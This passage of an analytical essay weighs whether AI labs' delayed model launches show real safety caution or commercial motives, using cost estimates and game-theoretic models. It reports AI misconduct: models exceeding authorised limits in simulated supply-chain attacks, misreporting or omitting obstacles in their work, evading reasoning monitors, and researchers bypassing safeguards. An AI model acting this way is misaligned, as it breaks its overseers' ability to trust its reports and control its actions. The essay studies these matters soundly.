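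Anthropic did not fully answer the charge. Asked about OpenAI's note, it referred Bloomberg to a statement by its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, about a deal with Google and Broadcom. That deal would provide about 3.5 gigawatts, but only from 2027. A few weeks later, a spokesperson said more directly that "compute is not a constraint", as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported. However, the spokesperson was responding to a report about adding more companies to the programme, and Anthropic may well have had enough chips for 70 more organisations without having enough for the public.

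Capacity was still tight when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June. Businesses that paid by use got the model at once, but subscriptions included it only until 22 June. After that, subscribers would have to pay extra until the company had "sufficient capacity" to restore it. Fable 5 was also priced 60 per cent below Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic described it as comparable or somewhat stronger. If models of this strength became cheaper to run in the two months between the launches, a company that cared only about money would have had a reason to delay a general release.

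But the June launch also weakens the claim that a shortage forced Anthropic to restrict the model in April. In June, Anthropic launched with too few chips by charging for use and limiting subscribers. It could have done the same in April, selling Mythos Preview at $25 and $125 to any business willing to pay and letting the price keep demand down. A shortage explains why Anthropic didn't offer the model to everyone for a flat fee, but it doesn't explain as well why a software company with money to spend couldn't buy it at any price. The shortage probably made the delay much less costly and may have made the decision easier, but it wasn't the only thing stopping a commercial launch.

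### What nine weeks might have cost

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 63 days after the announcement on 7 April. A careful company might have needed some of that time to build safeguards before it could launch in good conscience, but we should judge the signal by comparison with a company indifferent to risk, which could have skipped them. Such a company could probably have launched the model on 7 April, since Anthropic's staff had already been using it for six weeks.

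Anthropic's *run rate*, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was over $30 billion in early April and over $47 billion in May. At those rates, it took in about $5.2 billion to $8.1 billion during the 63-day delay. Nobody outside the company knows how much a public release of Mythos would have added. A 2 per cent increase in revenue would put the lost sales at $100 million to $160 million, and a 20 per cent increase would put them at $1 billion to $1.6 billion. The lost profit would be smaller, since Anthropic would have had to pay to run the model.

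The revenue figures are disputed. According to crypto.news, Dresser claims that Anthropic overstated its run rate by about $8 billion by counting money it shares with Google and Amazon when they sell its models. If she is right, the April figure should be about $22 billion, and the estimates based on it should be roughly a quarter lower.

Partners made up little of the loss, at least at first, because Anthropic gave them up to $100 million in credits to cover their use. At list prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, the full credits would pay for 800 billion tokens of the model's writing. Anthropic's expense was the computing power behind those tokens, which presumably cost less than the list price, plus $4 million in donations.

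Anthropic's internal use of the model reduced the cost of withholding it, by an amount that is hard to measure. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a forum post, reproduces a passage in which Anthropic wrote that it had come to use the model "quite broadly", often with less human involvement than with earlier models. The company could have done this after a public launch too, so only the benefit of having the model almost to itself offsets the cost. For nine weeks, most of its rivals could not use the model to write their own code or train on its answers. This advantage was probably not enormous. Anthropic judged that the model was not speeding up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, although it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

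The cost of the delay is the difference between what Anthropic earned and what it would have earned with Mythos on sale, so it could be large even though the company's run rate rose by more than half during the delay. If the run rate would otherwise have reached $50 billion in May, Anthropic was missing out on $3 billion a year in revenue even as its run rate grew by $17 billion. The rapid growth could mean that customers were eager to buy whatever Anthropic offered, which would make the delay expensive, or that Anthropic's chips were fully occupied with other models, which would make it cheap. Some of the growth may also have come from the publicity. We can't tell from the revenue figures alone which of these is true.

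Anthropic also spent money and effort on the safeguards that ended the delay. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of people working on them in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams. This is close to a reducible cost in Quek's sense, since the same classifiers can protect later models. The company also began keeping all customers' traffic with these models for 30 days to help detect attacks. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this had "real costs for us with customers". The company had promised some of them that it would keep nothing. Stratechery suspects that Anthropic will eventually train on the data, which would turn the cost into an advantage, but the company has said it will not.

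This suggests that the delay cost Anthropic something like hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and perhaps much less given the other uses it had for its chips. The publicity may have been worth more. If investors valued the company at $500 billion, to take a round figure, a rise of 1 per cent would be worth $5 billion to its shareholders, several times the highest cost estimate above. Nobody has shown that the restriction raised the valuation by 1 per cent, or that Anthropic expected it to. But the earlier game requires the delay to have cost more than the trust and publicity it brought, and it is far from clear that it did.

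### The government's restrictions in June

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic tested other models on the same material and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

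The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Fable 5 was back on sale the next day. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the policy volatile and notes that the European Union lost its access to Mythos only days after Anthropic offered it.

Anthropic probably lost a good deal of money in those 19 days, but the loss is not evidence of caution, because a company indifferent to safety would have obeyed the same order and lost the same sales. This period therefore doesn't belong in a tally of what Anthropic sacrificed for safety. The White House's opposition to a wider roll-out in April creates a similar but milder problem, because from then on an observer can't be sure how much of the restriction Anthropic would have kept by choice.

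Anthropic's objections to the order are a little more informative. Thompson asked why a company that called its model dangerous would release a version of it and then fight the government's restrictions on it. Anthropic answered that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts. It also said that a narrow flaw in the safeguards did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. A cautious company could sincerely hold this view, but it would also be convenient for a company indifferent to the risks.

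In June, Anthropic defended Fable 5 with the same argument about weaker models that critics had used in April to suggest that Mythos Preview was not especially dangerous. The company can consistently accept the argument for Fable 5 and reject it for Mythos Preview, because the Amazon researchers had unlocked only routine defensive work and not the abilities that Anthropic was still keeping from the public. But the evidence for that distinction came largely from Anthropic's own tests. The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

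## What do delayed launches at OpenAI, Google and Meta add?

Google, OpenAI and Meta have also held back AI models and given safety as a reason. Each had a different business to protect, so a delay that cost one company a lot could cost another little, or even be profitable.

| Model | How long the developer held it back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's LaMDA | About 22 months after announcing it | False or biased answers, and the risk to Google's reputation |
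| OpenAI's GPT-4 | About 7 months after training it | Safety testing and improvement |
| OpenAI's open-weight models | About 3 weeks past a planned launch | More safety tests |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Several weeks | Hacking ability |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled, with a successor 50 days later | Exceeding its instructions and misreporting its work |
| Meta's Muse | "Several months" | Safety and security |

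### Google's LaMDA and the green lane

In May 2021, eighteen months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, but did not let the public use it freely. In August 2022 Google let some people try LaMDA in an app with a few fixed activities, and in March 2023 it opened access to Bard, a chatbot that ran on a version of LaMDA.

Google's managers worried that such systems made false and biased statements. After ChatGPT appeared, Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI research, told staff that Google had more reputation to lose than a start-up. His concern proved justified in February 2023, when Google published an advertisement in which Bard made a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Even a company that did not care about the public would want to avoid such a loss, so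 Google's hesitation is weak evidence of caution.

Google also made most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might have given people less reason to click on them. As long as no rival had a popular chatbot, Google may have lost no money by waiting. But it lost Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two engineers who had worked on LaMDA and wanted to release it. They left in 2021 and founded the start-up Character.AI. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the start-up's technology and bring them back, an expense its managers are unlikely to have foreseen when they turned the two engineers down.

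In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's launch, the *New York Times* reported that Google planned a "green lane" to speed up its ethics reviews of AI products. Google would also reconsider how much risk it was willing to take.

Once a rival launches, a cautious company can have good reasons to end a delay that was justified before, because waiting then prevents less harm. The same was true of GPT-2 after the students published their copy.

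This excuse covers only the harm that the rival has already made unavoidable, such as the start of a race. ChatGPT did not reduce the harm that Bard's false answers could do to Bard's users. So a cautious Google had a reason to launch sooner than planned, but not to accept a worse product. The green lane may only have removed queues from a slow process, which would be harmless. A decision to accept more risk is harder to reconcile with the idea that concern for users had kept LaMDA private.

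### Seven months with GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it in March 2023. It said it had spent the time testing the model and making it safer, with help from more than 50 outside experts who tried to make it misbehave.

OpenAI withheld GPT-4 for seven months, a long time for what would have been the strongest model on the market. But the company had no paid chatbot until February 2023, and before ChatGPT it had little idea how many people would want one. Some of the work during the delay was also ordinary product development, since a model that has only been pre-trained doesn't reliably follow instructions. And part of the public got access early, because Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine five weeks before OpenAI's launch. That version soon produced threats and declarations of love in conversations with some users.

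CSET argued that the launch of ChatGPT overshadowed GPT-4's system card, and an example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose observers start with a 30 per cent belief that OpenAI is cautious, which is odds of 3 to 7. If a cautious company is twice as likely as an indifferent one to spend seven months on tests, the odds rise to 6 to 7, or 46 per cent. If a cautious company is only half as likely as an indifferent one to launch ChatGPT in the way OpenAI did, the odds fall back to 3 to 7. OpenAI would then have delayed GPT-4 without gaining any trust.

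OpenAI can reply that ChatGPT ran on a weaker model that its customers were already using, so the two launches needed different amounts of care. That is reasonable, but it depends on OpenAI having had no idea how much a free, simple interface would matter.

The system card also says that OpenAI asked forecasters how to reduce the danger of GPT-4 speeding up competition between developers. They suggested waiting another six months and launching more quietly. OpenAI did not follow this advice and launched in March. The delay before the launch is therefore better evidence that OpenAI cared how GPT-4 behaved than that it cared about a race, the danger Amodei later gave as his reason for not launching Claude.

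### Weights that nobody can recall

After GPT-2, OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until 2025. Altman promised one for early that summer. In June he delayed it, saying that his researchers had found something unexpected and needed more time. In July, days before the new launch date, he delayed it again so that OpenAI could run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He pointed out that nobody can take weights back once they are published. OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August.

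A calculation shows why Altman's point matters. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its model has a serious flaw, which would do harm worth 10 a month for as long as people could exploit it. If the model runs on the developer's own servers and the developer can fix the flaw within a month, the expected harm is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. If the developer publishes the weights and criminals find them useful for two years, the expected harm is 0.05 × 10 × 24 = 12. Extra tests that would find the flaw and cost 3 are therefore worth running only in the second case.

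An indifferent developer ignores this harm in both cases, so in principle publishing weights widens the range of delays that only a cautious developer would accept.

The July delay probably fell short of that range, because OpenAI gave up little by waiting. It was going to give the models away, so it lost no sales, and it waited only about three weeks. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid comparison with Kimi K2, a much larger open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released on the day of Altman's announcement. OpenAI had already postponed the release once for reasons unrelated to safety.

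OpenAI's tests are better evidence of caution than the delay. It trained a version of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker with the weights could, and published the results. It concluded that even this version did not reach the High level in its own rules. Some of that work may have predated July, but a company that only wanted more time to polish the model would not have needed to do any of it.

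### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of rules it first published in 2023, reserves the Critical level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework also required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

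OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. It had never announced an earlier launch date, so outsiders can't tell how late the model was. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks.

OpenAI did give some evidence of danger. Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in its training data, the company built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in an attack.

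OpenAI staged the general release of Astra, but only briefly. The Next Web (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got it first and that paying ChatGPT users would get it within days, which is too little time to learn much about misuse. OpenAI restricted the strongest hacking functions for longer, giving them to a small group of testers, and planned to admit more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

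OpenAI's figures help explain that restriction. In tests with prompts designed to bypass its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But if attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would still have a 59 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI had other filters besides the model's own refusals, so the real chance should be lower.

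The framework constrained OpenAI to some extent, because people would have noticed if it had rated a model Critical and then carried on as before. But OpenAI tests and rates its own models. A company indifferent to risk could have stopped testing once Astra reached High, the level below Critical, and avoided the delay. So the rating itself is probably better evidence of caution than the delay that followed.

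A rating of Critical is also good publicity for a product that companies buy to find flaws in software. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap" and said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had also just been publicly embarrassed in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. After that, even a careless company might have delayed its next launch for a few weeks to reassure customers and officials.

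On the other hand, OpenAI was already releasing models more slowly than its rivals, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so further delay was probably unwelcome. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It added a system that monitors Astra's actions whenever it uses outside tools, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called "significant compute cost". OpenAI did not publish the amount, but a company that delayed a launch because it lacked chips would be unlikely to use more of them for monitoring.

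OpenAI and AISI got very different results when they tested Astra. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date and reported that it was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised limits. In one OpenAI test, which gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat, Sol cheated in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that when AISI tested Astra before the public release, the model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of simulations, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. In some runs Astra continued after being told that anything not listed was off limits.

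AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation, so the result doesn't prove that the product was unsafe. But it does show that a developer can hold back a model, make real improvements and still release it with a fault that its own tests missed. Within weeks, OpenAI reported the same kind of fault in Astra's successor.

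### GPT-6.1 Astra and the cancelled launch

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex, in October. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dropped the plan. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), the model wrote and handled long tasks better than its predecessor. But it also started work without asking, tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe, and more often gave false accounts of what it had and had not done.

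OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" and described a trade-off. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks, which customers want, but a model that keeps going despite obstacles may also exceed limits that its user has set. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that Jain found the right balance hard to strike.

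OpenAI had not publicly promised an October launch, so it could have released a better version later and few people would have known about the delay. It chose to discuss the delay in Jain's interview with the newspaper. The disclosure was unflattering, whereas calling a model too powerful to release also praises it. OpenAI told customers, who were deciding whether to trust its agents with their work, that its newest agent misreported what it did.

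In the earlier game, this makes *P*, the publicity gained by withholding, smaller and perhaps negative. If *P* is −20 instead of zero, an indifferent developer will refuse any delay that costs more than 30, rather than 50. A fairly cheap delay can then be good evidence of caution. In practice *P* might not fall, because some customers will admire a company for being frank, and OpenAI may have expected them to.

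The more serious difficulty is that these safety faults are also product faults. If an agent deletes the wrong files and then denies it, the customer may cancel the contract or sue. Rai notes that OpenAI was already under scrutiny because an experimental model had got into an Australian health database. Even a company that cared only about itself would hesitate to launch in those circumstances.

The earlier game left this out by assuming that an indifferent developer gains nothing from preventing harm. Let *h* be the commercial damage that any developer would avoid by waiting, and let *H* be the total harm that a cautious developer sees, including *h*. Only the cautious developer withholds when

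*B* + *P* + *h* < *L* ≤ *B* + *P* + *H*

If *B* is 50, *P* is zero and *H* is 60, an *h* of 30 narrows the range from 50–110 to 80–110. If the publicity is also bad, with *P* at −20, the range is 60–90. The bad publicity therefore makes the cancellation stronger evidence of caution, but the faults that caused it weaken that evidence, because they would have driven customers away from OpenAI.

#### What the cancellation cost

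The delay cost OpenAI only the revenue the upgrade would have added, because GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Customers therefore waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an upgrade than they would have with an October launch. As an illustration with invented figures, if Astra earned $1 billion a month and the upgrade would have raised that by 5 per cent, the delay would have cost between about $28 million and $78 million.

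At its developer conference on 29 September, the day after the news broke, OpenAI also upgraded Sol, its cheaper line of models, to version 6.1. This made the cancellation much less disappointing. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* reports that in the next generation, Sol came within half a point of Astra on a demanding programming test at about a fifth of the cost. There are no public figures on whether the 6.1 models were as close, but if they were, many programmers would hardly have missed the more expensive one.

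The Sol launch fits OpenAI's own account at least as well as it fits a chip shortage, because a company that applied a real safety standard would expect some models to pass and others to fail. A chip shortage would also explain selling the cheap model and shelving the expensive one, but OpenAI continued to serve GPT-6 Astra, and nothing suggests that the new version would have cost much more to run. On 26 October OpenAI published safety results for a third model in the family, GPT-6.1 Terra, in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The results include tests of whether the model respected warnings and avoided deceiving users.

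OpenAI also kept most of what it had built. According to InfoCity, it planned to train the base of GPT-6.1 Astra further with reinforcement learning and develop new GPT-6 models from it. It therefore lost part of the later training and a few weeks of sales, but not the long and expensive pre-training. That is a much smaller sacrifice than "scrapped" suggests. A sensible, cautious company would do the same, since throwing away a base model it can repair makes nobody safer.

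The effect on investors is harder to judge. By mid-November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off its stock market listing until the following year. Just 0.01% of that valuation is $125 million, more than the whole hypothetical loss above, so a tiny change in investors' opinion would have mattered more to OpenAI than the lost sales. But nobody knows which way their opinion moved. Some may have welcomed a careful company, while others may have worried that it couldn't control its best model. A company trying mainly to impress investors would probably have chosen a safer way than reporting that its new model was in some respects worse than the old one.

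#### What the successor showed

If OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its faults, the next version should not have had them, but the public evidence on this is incomplete. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading some monitoring of its written reasoning.

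Omitting an obstacle is close to one of the faults that stopped the October launch, the failure to give users an honest account of the work. GPT-6.2 may have been much better in this respect than GPT-6.1 Astra, the version OpenAI cancelled, but OpenAI compared it only with GPT-6. Without scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI improved the model enough to release it or lowered its standard for release.

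OpenAI had commercial reasons to launch quickly. It released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut, charged 20 per cent less than for GPT-6 Astra, and claimed that the new model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work. This suggests that a much longer delay in the autumn, which OpenAI did not choose, would have been expensive, but it does not show that OpenAI cut corners.

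The cancellation is still better evidence of caution than OpenAI's delay of its open-weight models. The company that cancelled withheld a model more capable than the one it was selling and volunteered specific reasons that made it look bad. But it waited only a short time, it had a substitute ready, and a prudent company that cared only about its customers might have done the same.

### Meta's several months

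On 15 September 2026, days after Amodei called for developers to slow down, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disclosed in a post on X that Meta had postponed Muse by several months to work on safety and security. He said Meta had done this as part of its daily work, without first asking everyone else to do the same, because it was clearly right "for people and for us". Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar* (2026) carried these words in Spanish.

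Zuckerberg argued against a coordinated slowdown because he thought developers already had strong commercial and legal reasons to make their systems safe, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026). In his view, people would not want agents that ignored their instructions, and companies whose models did harm would face consequences, so each laboratory could set its own pace. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar argument that week, and Zuckerberg agreed with him, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

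This argument undermines the delay as evidence of Meta's caution. If the market and the courts already punish unsafe products as severely as Zuckerberg believes, *h* is nearly as large as *H*, and an indifferent company would have delayed Muse for just as long. If he is wrong, the delay is better evidence that Meta is cautious. But his case against a common slowdown is then weaker, because other companies can't be relied on to delay unsafe products.

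Outsiders also have little to check, because Zuckerberg gave no original launch date and did not describe the faults Meta had found. News reports differ on whether Muse was a personal agent (Infobae) or an advanced model (ETV Bharat). A broken payment system can delay an agent, and poor scores against rivals can delay a model. Either delay leaves time for more safety tests.

The most likely rival explanation is that Muse was not good enough. In October, Forlini (2026) presented Meta's arrival among the leading developers as news in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*. If Meta was still behind them earlier in the year, it gave up less by waiting than a leader would have, and it could use the delay to catch up. Meta also earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so a late AI product did little immediate damage to its income.

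Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta was devoting most of its computing power to serving users rather than to a race to build AI that improves itself, and he suggested that other laboratories could give similar guarantees. If outsiders could verify such a guarantee, it might reveal more than a delay does, because a company determined to win that race would find it very hard to keep. Meta probably gave up little by offering one, since serving billions of users is already its business.

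## How can an observer tell caution from publicity, scarce computing power or an unfinished product?

Zuckerberg gave so few details about Muse that almost any explanation fits its delay. Other delays left more evidence, which an observer can compare with what they would expect to see under each explanation.

### What each explanation predicts

A cautious developer should be able to name a danger and should end the delay when that danger shrinks, for instance because new safeguards work or defenders have fixed their software. It should be willing to wait even if nobody would know about the delay. It should also restrict its own staff's use of the model if that use poses the same danger.

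A company that delays a release for publicity has to announce the delay. It will prefer to cite a danger that makes its model sound impressive, such as being too capable to release, and it has little reason to keep waiting once the attention fades.

A company that lacks computing power will usually ration the model with high prices, usage limits or waiting lists, and its other products will often be short of capacity too. It should release the model after it gets new chips or finds a way to run the model with less computing power. A shortage can't explain withheld weights, including those of GPT-2 and OpenAI's open-weight models, because users run weights on their own machines.

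If the product is unfinished or weak, the company will probably avoid outside testers and give vague reasons for withholding it. The version it later sells should differ noticeably from the one it withheld.

### Tests an outsider can apply

A silent delay is unlikely to be a bid for publicity. But companies rarely announce that a product isn't ready or that they are short of chips, so silence fits those explanations as well as it fits caution. Anthropic's silence about Claude in 2022 is therefore much stronger evidence against a publicity motive than against the possibility that Claude wasn't ready.

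The best evidence that a model was ready is that people were already relying on it, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview. To judge whether the model was too expensive to serve, an observer should ask whether the developer could have served at least a few paying customers.

*Did partners pay for access?* If they paid full price, the model was good enough to sell, and the developer recovered some of the revenue it lost by limiting the release. If they got access free, the developer gave up more revenue, and a severe chip shortage is less likely, because a company desperate for computing power would not normally give it away. Free access for large companies may still be a sales campaign.

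An observer can check whether the release followed a stated safety condition or new hardware. A condition is useful evidence if the developer published it beforehand and the model could have failed it. OpenAI set no such condition for GPT-2. Anthropic released Fable 5 after building new classifiers, while its chips were still scarce, so safeguards are a more likely reason for the release date than new hardware.

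*Did outsiders confirm the danger?* AISI's simulated attack is one confirmation for Mythos Preview. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) cites another from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which reported using the model to find and fix 271 flaws, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Such results make it very unlikely that the model was weak, but they don't rule out publicity as a motive.

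A disclosure that embarrasses the developer is hard to explain as advertising, but it may support another commercial explanation. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, for example, suggested that the product was unfinished.

None of these tests can exclude every commercial explanation. A delay would be strong evidence of caution if the developer kept it quiet, the model worked and was cheap to serve, and internal documents from the time recorded the safety reason, but no known case meets all of these conditions.

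### Why one commercial reason doesn't settle the matter

Proof that a company was short of chips doesn't rule out caution as another reason for the delay. Suppose a launch would bring in 100, but the company would lose 60 by taking chips from other products, and its managers put the harm from a launch at 50. With only the shortage, the company would still gain 40, and with only the concern about harm it would gain 50, so it would launch in either case. With both, it would lose 10, so it waits.

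The shortage in this example is real, but the delay is still evidence of caution, because an indifferent company with the same shortage would have launched. If the shortage had cost 120, every company would have waited, and the delay would be evidence only of the shortage.

Even then, the sceptic has not shown that the company is careless. Proof of a sufficient commercial reason only returns the observer to the opinion they held before the delay. Suppose 300 of 1,000 developers are cautious, and half of the cautious developers and half of the others have a shortage severe enough to stop a launch. All 300 cautious developers delay, as do the 350 others with shortages, so 46 per cent of those that delay are cautious. If the observer then learns that a particular developer had a severe shortage, the relevant group is the 500 developers with shortages. Of these, 150 are cautious, which is 30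 per cent, the same share as among all 1,000.

### Quiet periods without a safety problem

In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) models a single firm that cares about safety only for its effect on profit, and derives a long silence followed by a sudden launch. The same pattern can look like a company struggling with a safety problem.

Only the firm sees the state of its technology and reputation, which drifts up and down at random. It can make a *patch*, which is cheap and easy to reverse, or a *pivot*, such as a new base model, which is expensive and hard to reverse. It also decides how often to publish performance and safety results, which buyers use to form an imperfect opinion of the firm.

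Because every change has a fixed cost, the firm does nothing for a while and then acts when the state reaches one of two thresholds. A much simpler calculation than Buhai's shows why waiting pays. Suppose each launch costs 18, and each month of unreleased progress adds 1 to what the firm loses every month in sales. A firm that launches every *T* months then bears an average monthly cost of

18/*T* + *T*/2

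This is 7.5 if the firm launches every three months, 6 if it launches every six months, and 7.5 if it launches once a year. The firm does best by launching every six months, even though nobody there has thought about safety.

Buhai also explains why the firm might stop publishing results just before a turning point. When buyers are almost persuaded, good news can barely speed up a sale that is about to happen, but bad news could delay it. In the model, the firm announces these quiet periods in advance, so buyers expect them, and silence is "not itself a signal".

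An observer should compare a delay with the company's normal interval between launches before looking for a special reason. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Few customers would have noticed a gap if the company had not mentioned the model it cancelled in between.

The firm in Buhai's theory has no competitors, so it faces no risk that someone else will launch first, which is often the main risk of waiting in this industry. Real developers also seldom publish a schedule of when they will stay silent, and a company that stops publishing results is not necessarily withholding a finished model. If the theory is right, company announcements should become less frequent before a major launch and then surge. Buhai describes how to test this but has not yet done so.

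### How rivals shorten the wait

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two competing firms that each choose when to release an AI system. The systems improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Waiting gives a firm a better product but postpones its income, and whichever firm releases first takes more than half the market. Better products do less harm in this model, but the firms ignore harm altogether.

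Without a rival, a firm releases when the value of its product is growing at exactly the rate at which it discounts future income. In Qi's numerical example, quality after time *t* is 1 − *e*⁻ᵗ and the discount rate is 10 per cent, so the firm waits until

*e*⁻ᵗ / (1 − *e*⁻ᵗ) = 0.1

which happens at *t* = 2.40. The best date for society, which counts the harm as well, is 2.64. A firm that cares nothing about harm would thus wait for about 91 per cent of the ideal time just to improve its product. Google was in a similar position with LaMDA before ChatGPT, when it had no popular chatbot to compete with.

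When a firm has a rival and whoever releases first gets 70 per cent of the market, the release date falls to 0.38. The product then has about a third of its maximum quality, compared with nine-tenths at 2.40. Each firm wants to release just before the other, so both keep moving their dates earlier until going first is worth no more than going second. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for competitors whose systems might cause a common catastrophe. They deploy when the prize is still too small to justify the danger to society, and it falls further short as the possible damage grows.

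A delay is therefore more informative when a competitor is close behind. A delay that continues after a rival has launched may be weaker evidence of caution, because in Qi's model the second firm then has nobody left to beat and does best to wait until 2.40. The decision to delay is harder earlier, when a developer is ahead and expects others to catch up.

A delay that ends soon after a rival's launch is just as ambiguous. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms with similar technologies that may or may not be safe. If one deploys, both learn something about the danger. When the technology is fairly safe, the firms may race to deploy. When it is riskier, each may wait to learn from the other's deployment, and when it is riskier still, neither deploys early. Anthropic's launch of Claude after ChatGPT fits a strategy of waiting to learn from a rival,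 but it also fits Amodei's account, in which the reason for restraint disappeared once the race had begun.

Qi has a commercial explanation for announced withholding too. A firm with an excellent model can publish a paper about it before selling it to increase later demand, while a firm with a mediocre model would rather not reveal it. The paper is then a sign of quality and need not have anything to do with caution. Qi only sketches a proof of this. He also expects a firm that has made a large leap in capability to wait longer than one with a small improvement, so the most impressive models might be late for purely commercial reasons.

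Qi's model has serious limits. It assumes that better AI models do less harm, which is often wrong for hacking, because the skill that makes an AI model valuable also makes it dangerous. It also assumes that firms gain nothing from using an unreleased AI model internally. Qi concludes that both firms release together at 0.38, but with these numbers each would then earn about 0.15, and either could earn 0.21 by waiting for the other to release first. The prediction that rivals launch at the same time therefore needs a better argument. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Qi labels it preliminary and incomplete.

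### How long a head start do defenders need?

When a developer says it is holding a model back to help defenders, an observer can compare the length of the delay with the time defenders need. Landolt and his co-authors make this comparison possible by modelling a developer that gives a new AI model to a defender at once and to an attacker some weeks later. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working attack, or work backwards from the patch once it is out.

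The researchers needed weekly chances of success for each step. They got them by having an AI model, GPT-5.1, play five kinds of security expert and convert published test results into probabilities. For someone using Mythos Preview, the estimates were 31 per cent for finding a flaw and 26 per cent for turning it into an attack. The average wait for each step is one divided by its probability, so the attacker needs

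1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7 weeks

A defender with the same model needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch, because patching takes more steps. If the attacker has only Claude Opus 4.6, the attack takes about 12 weeks, so the defender will usually ship first.

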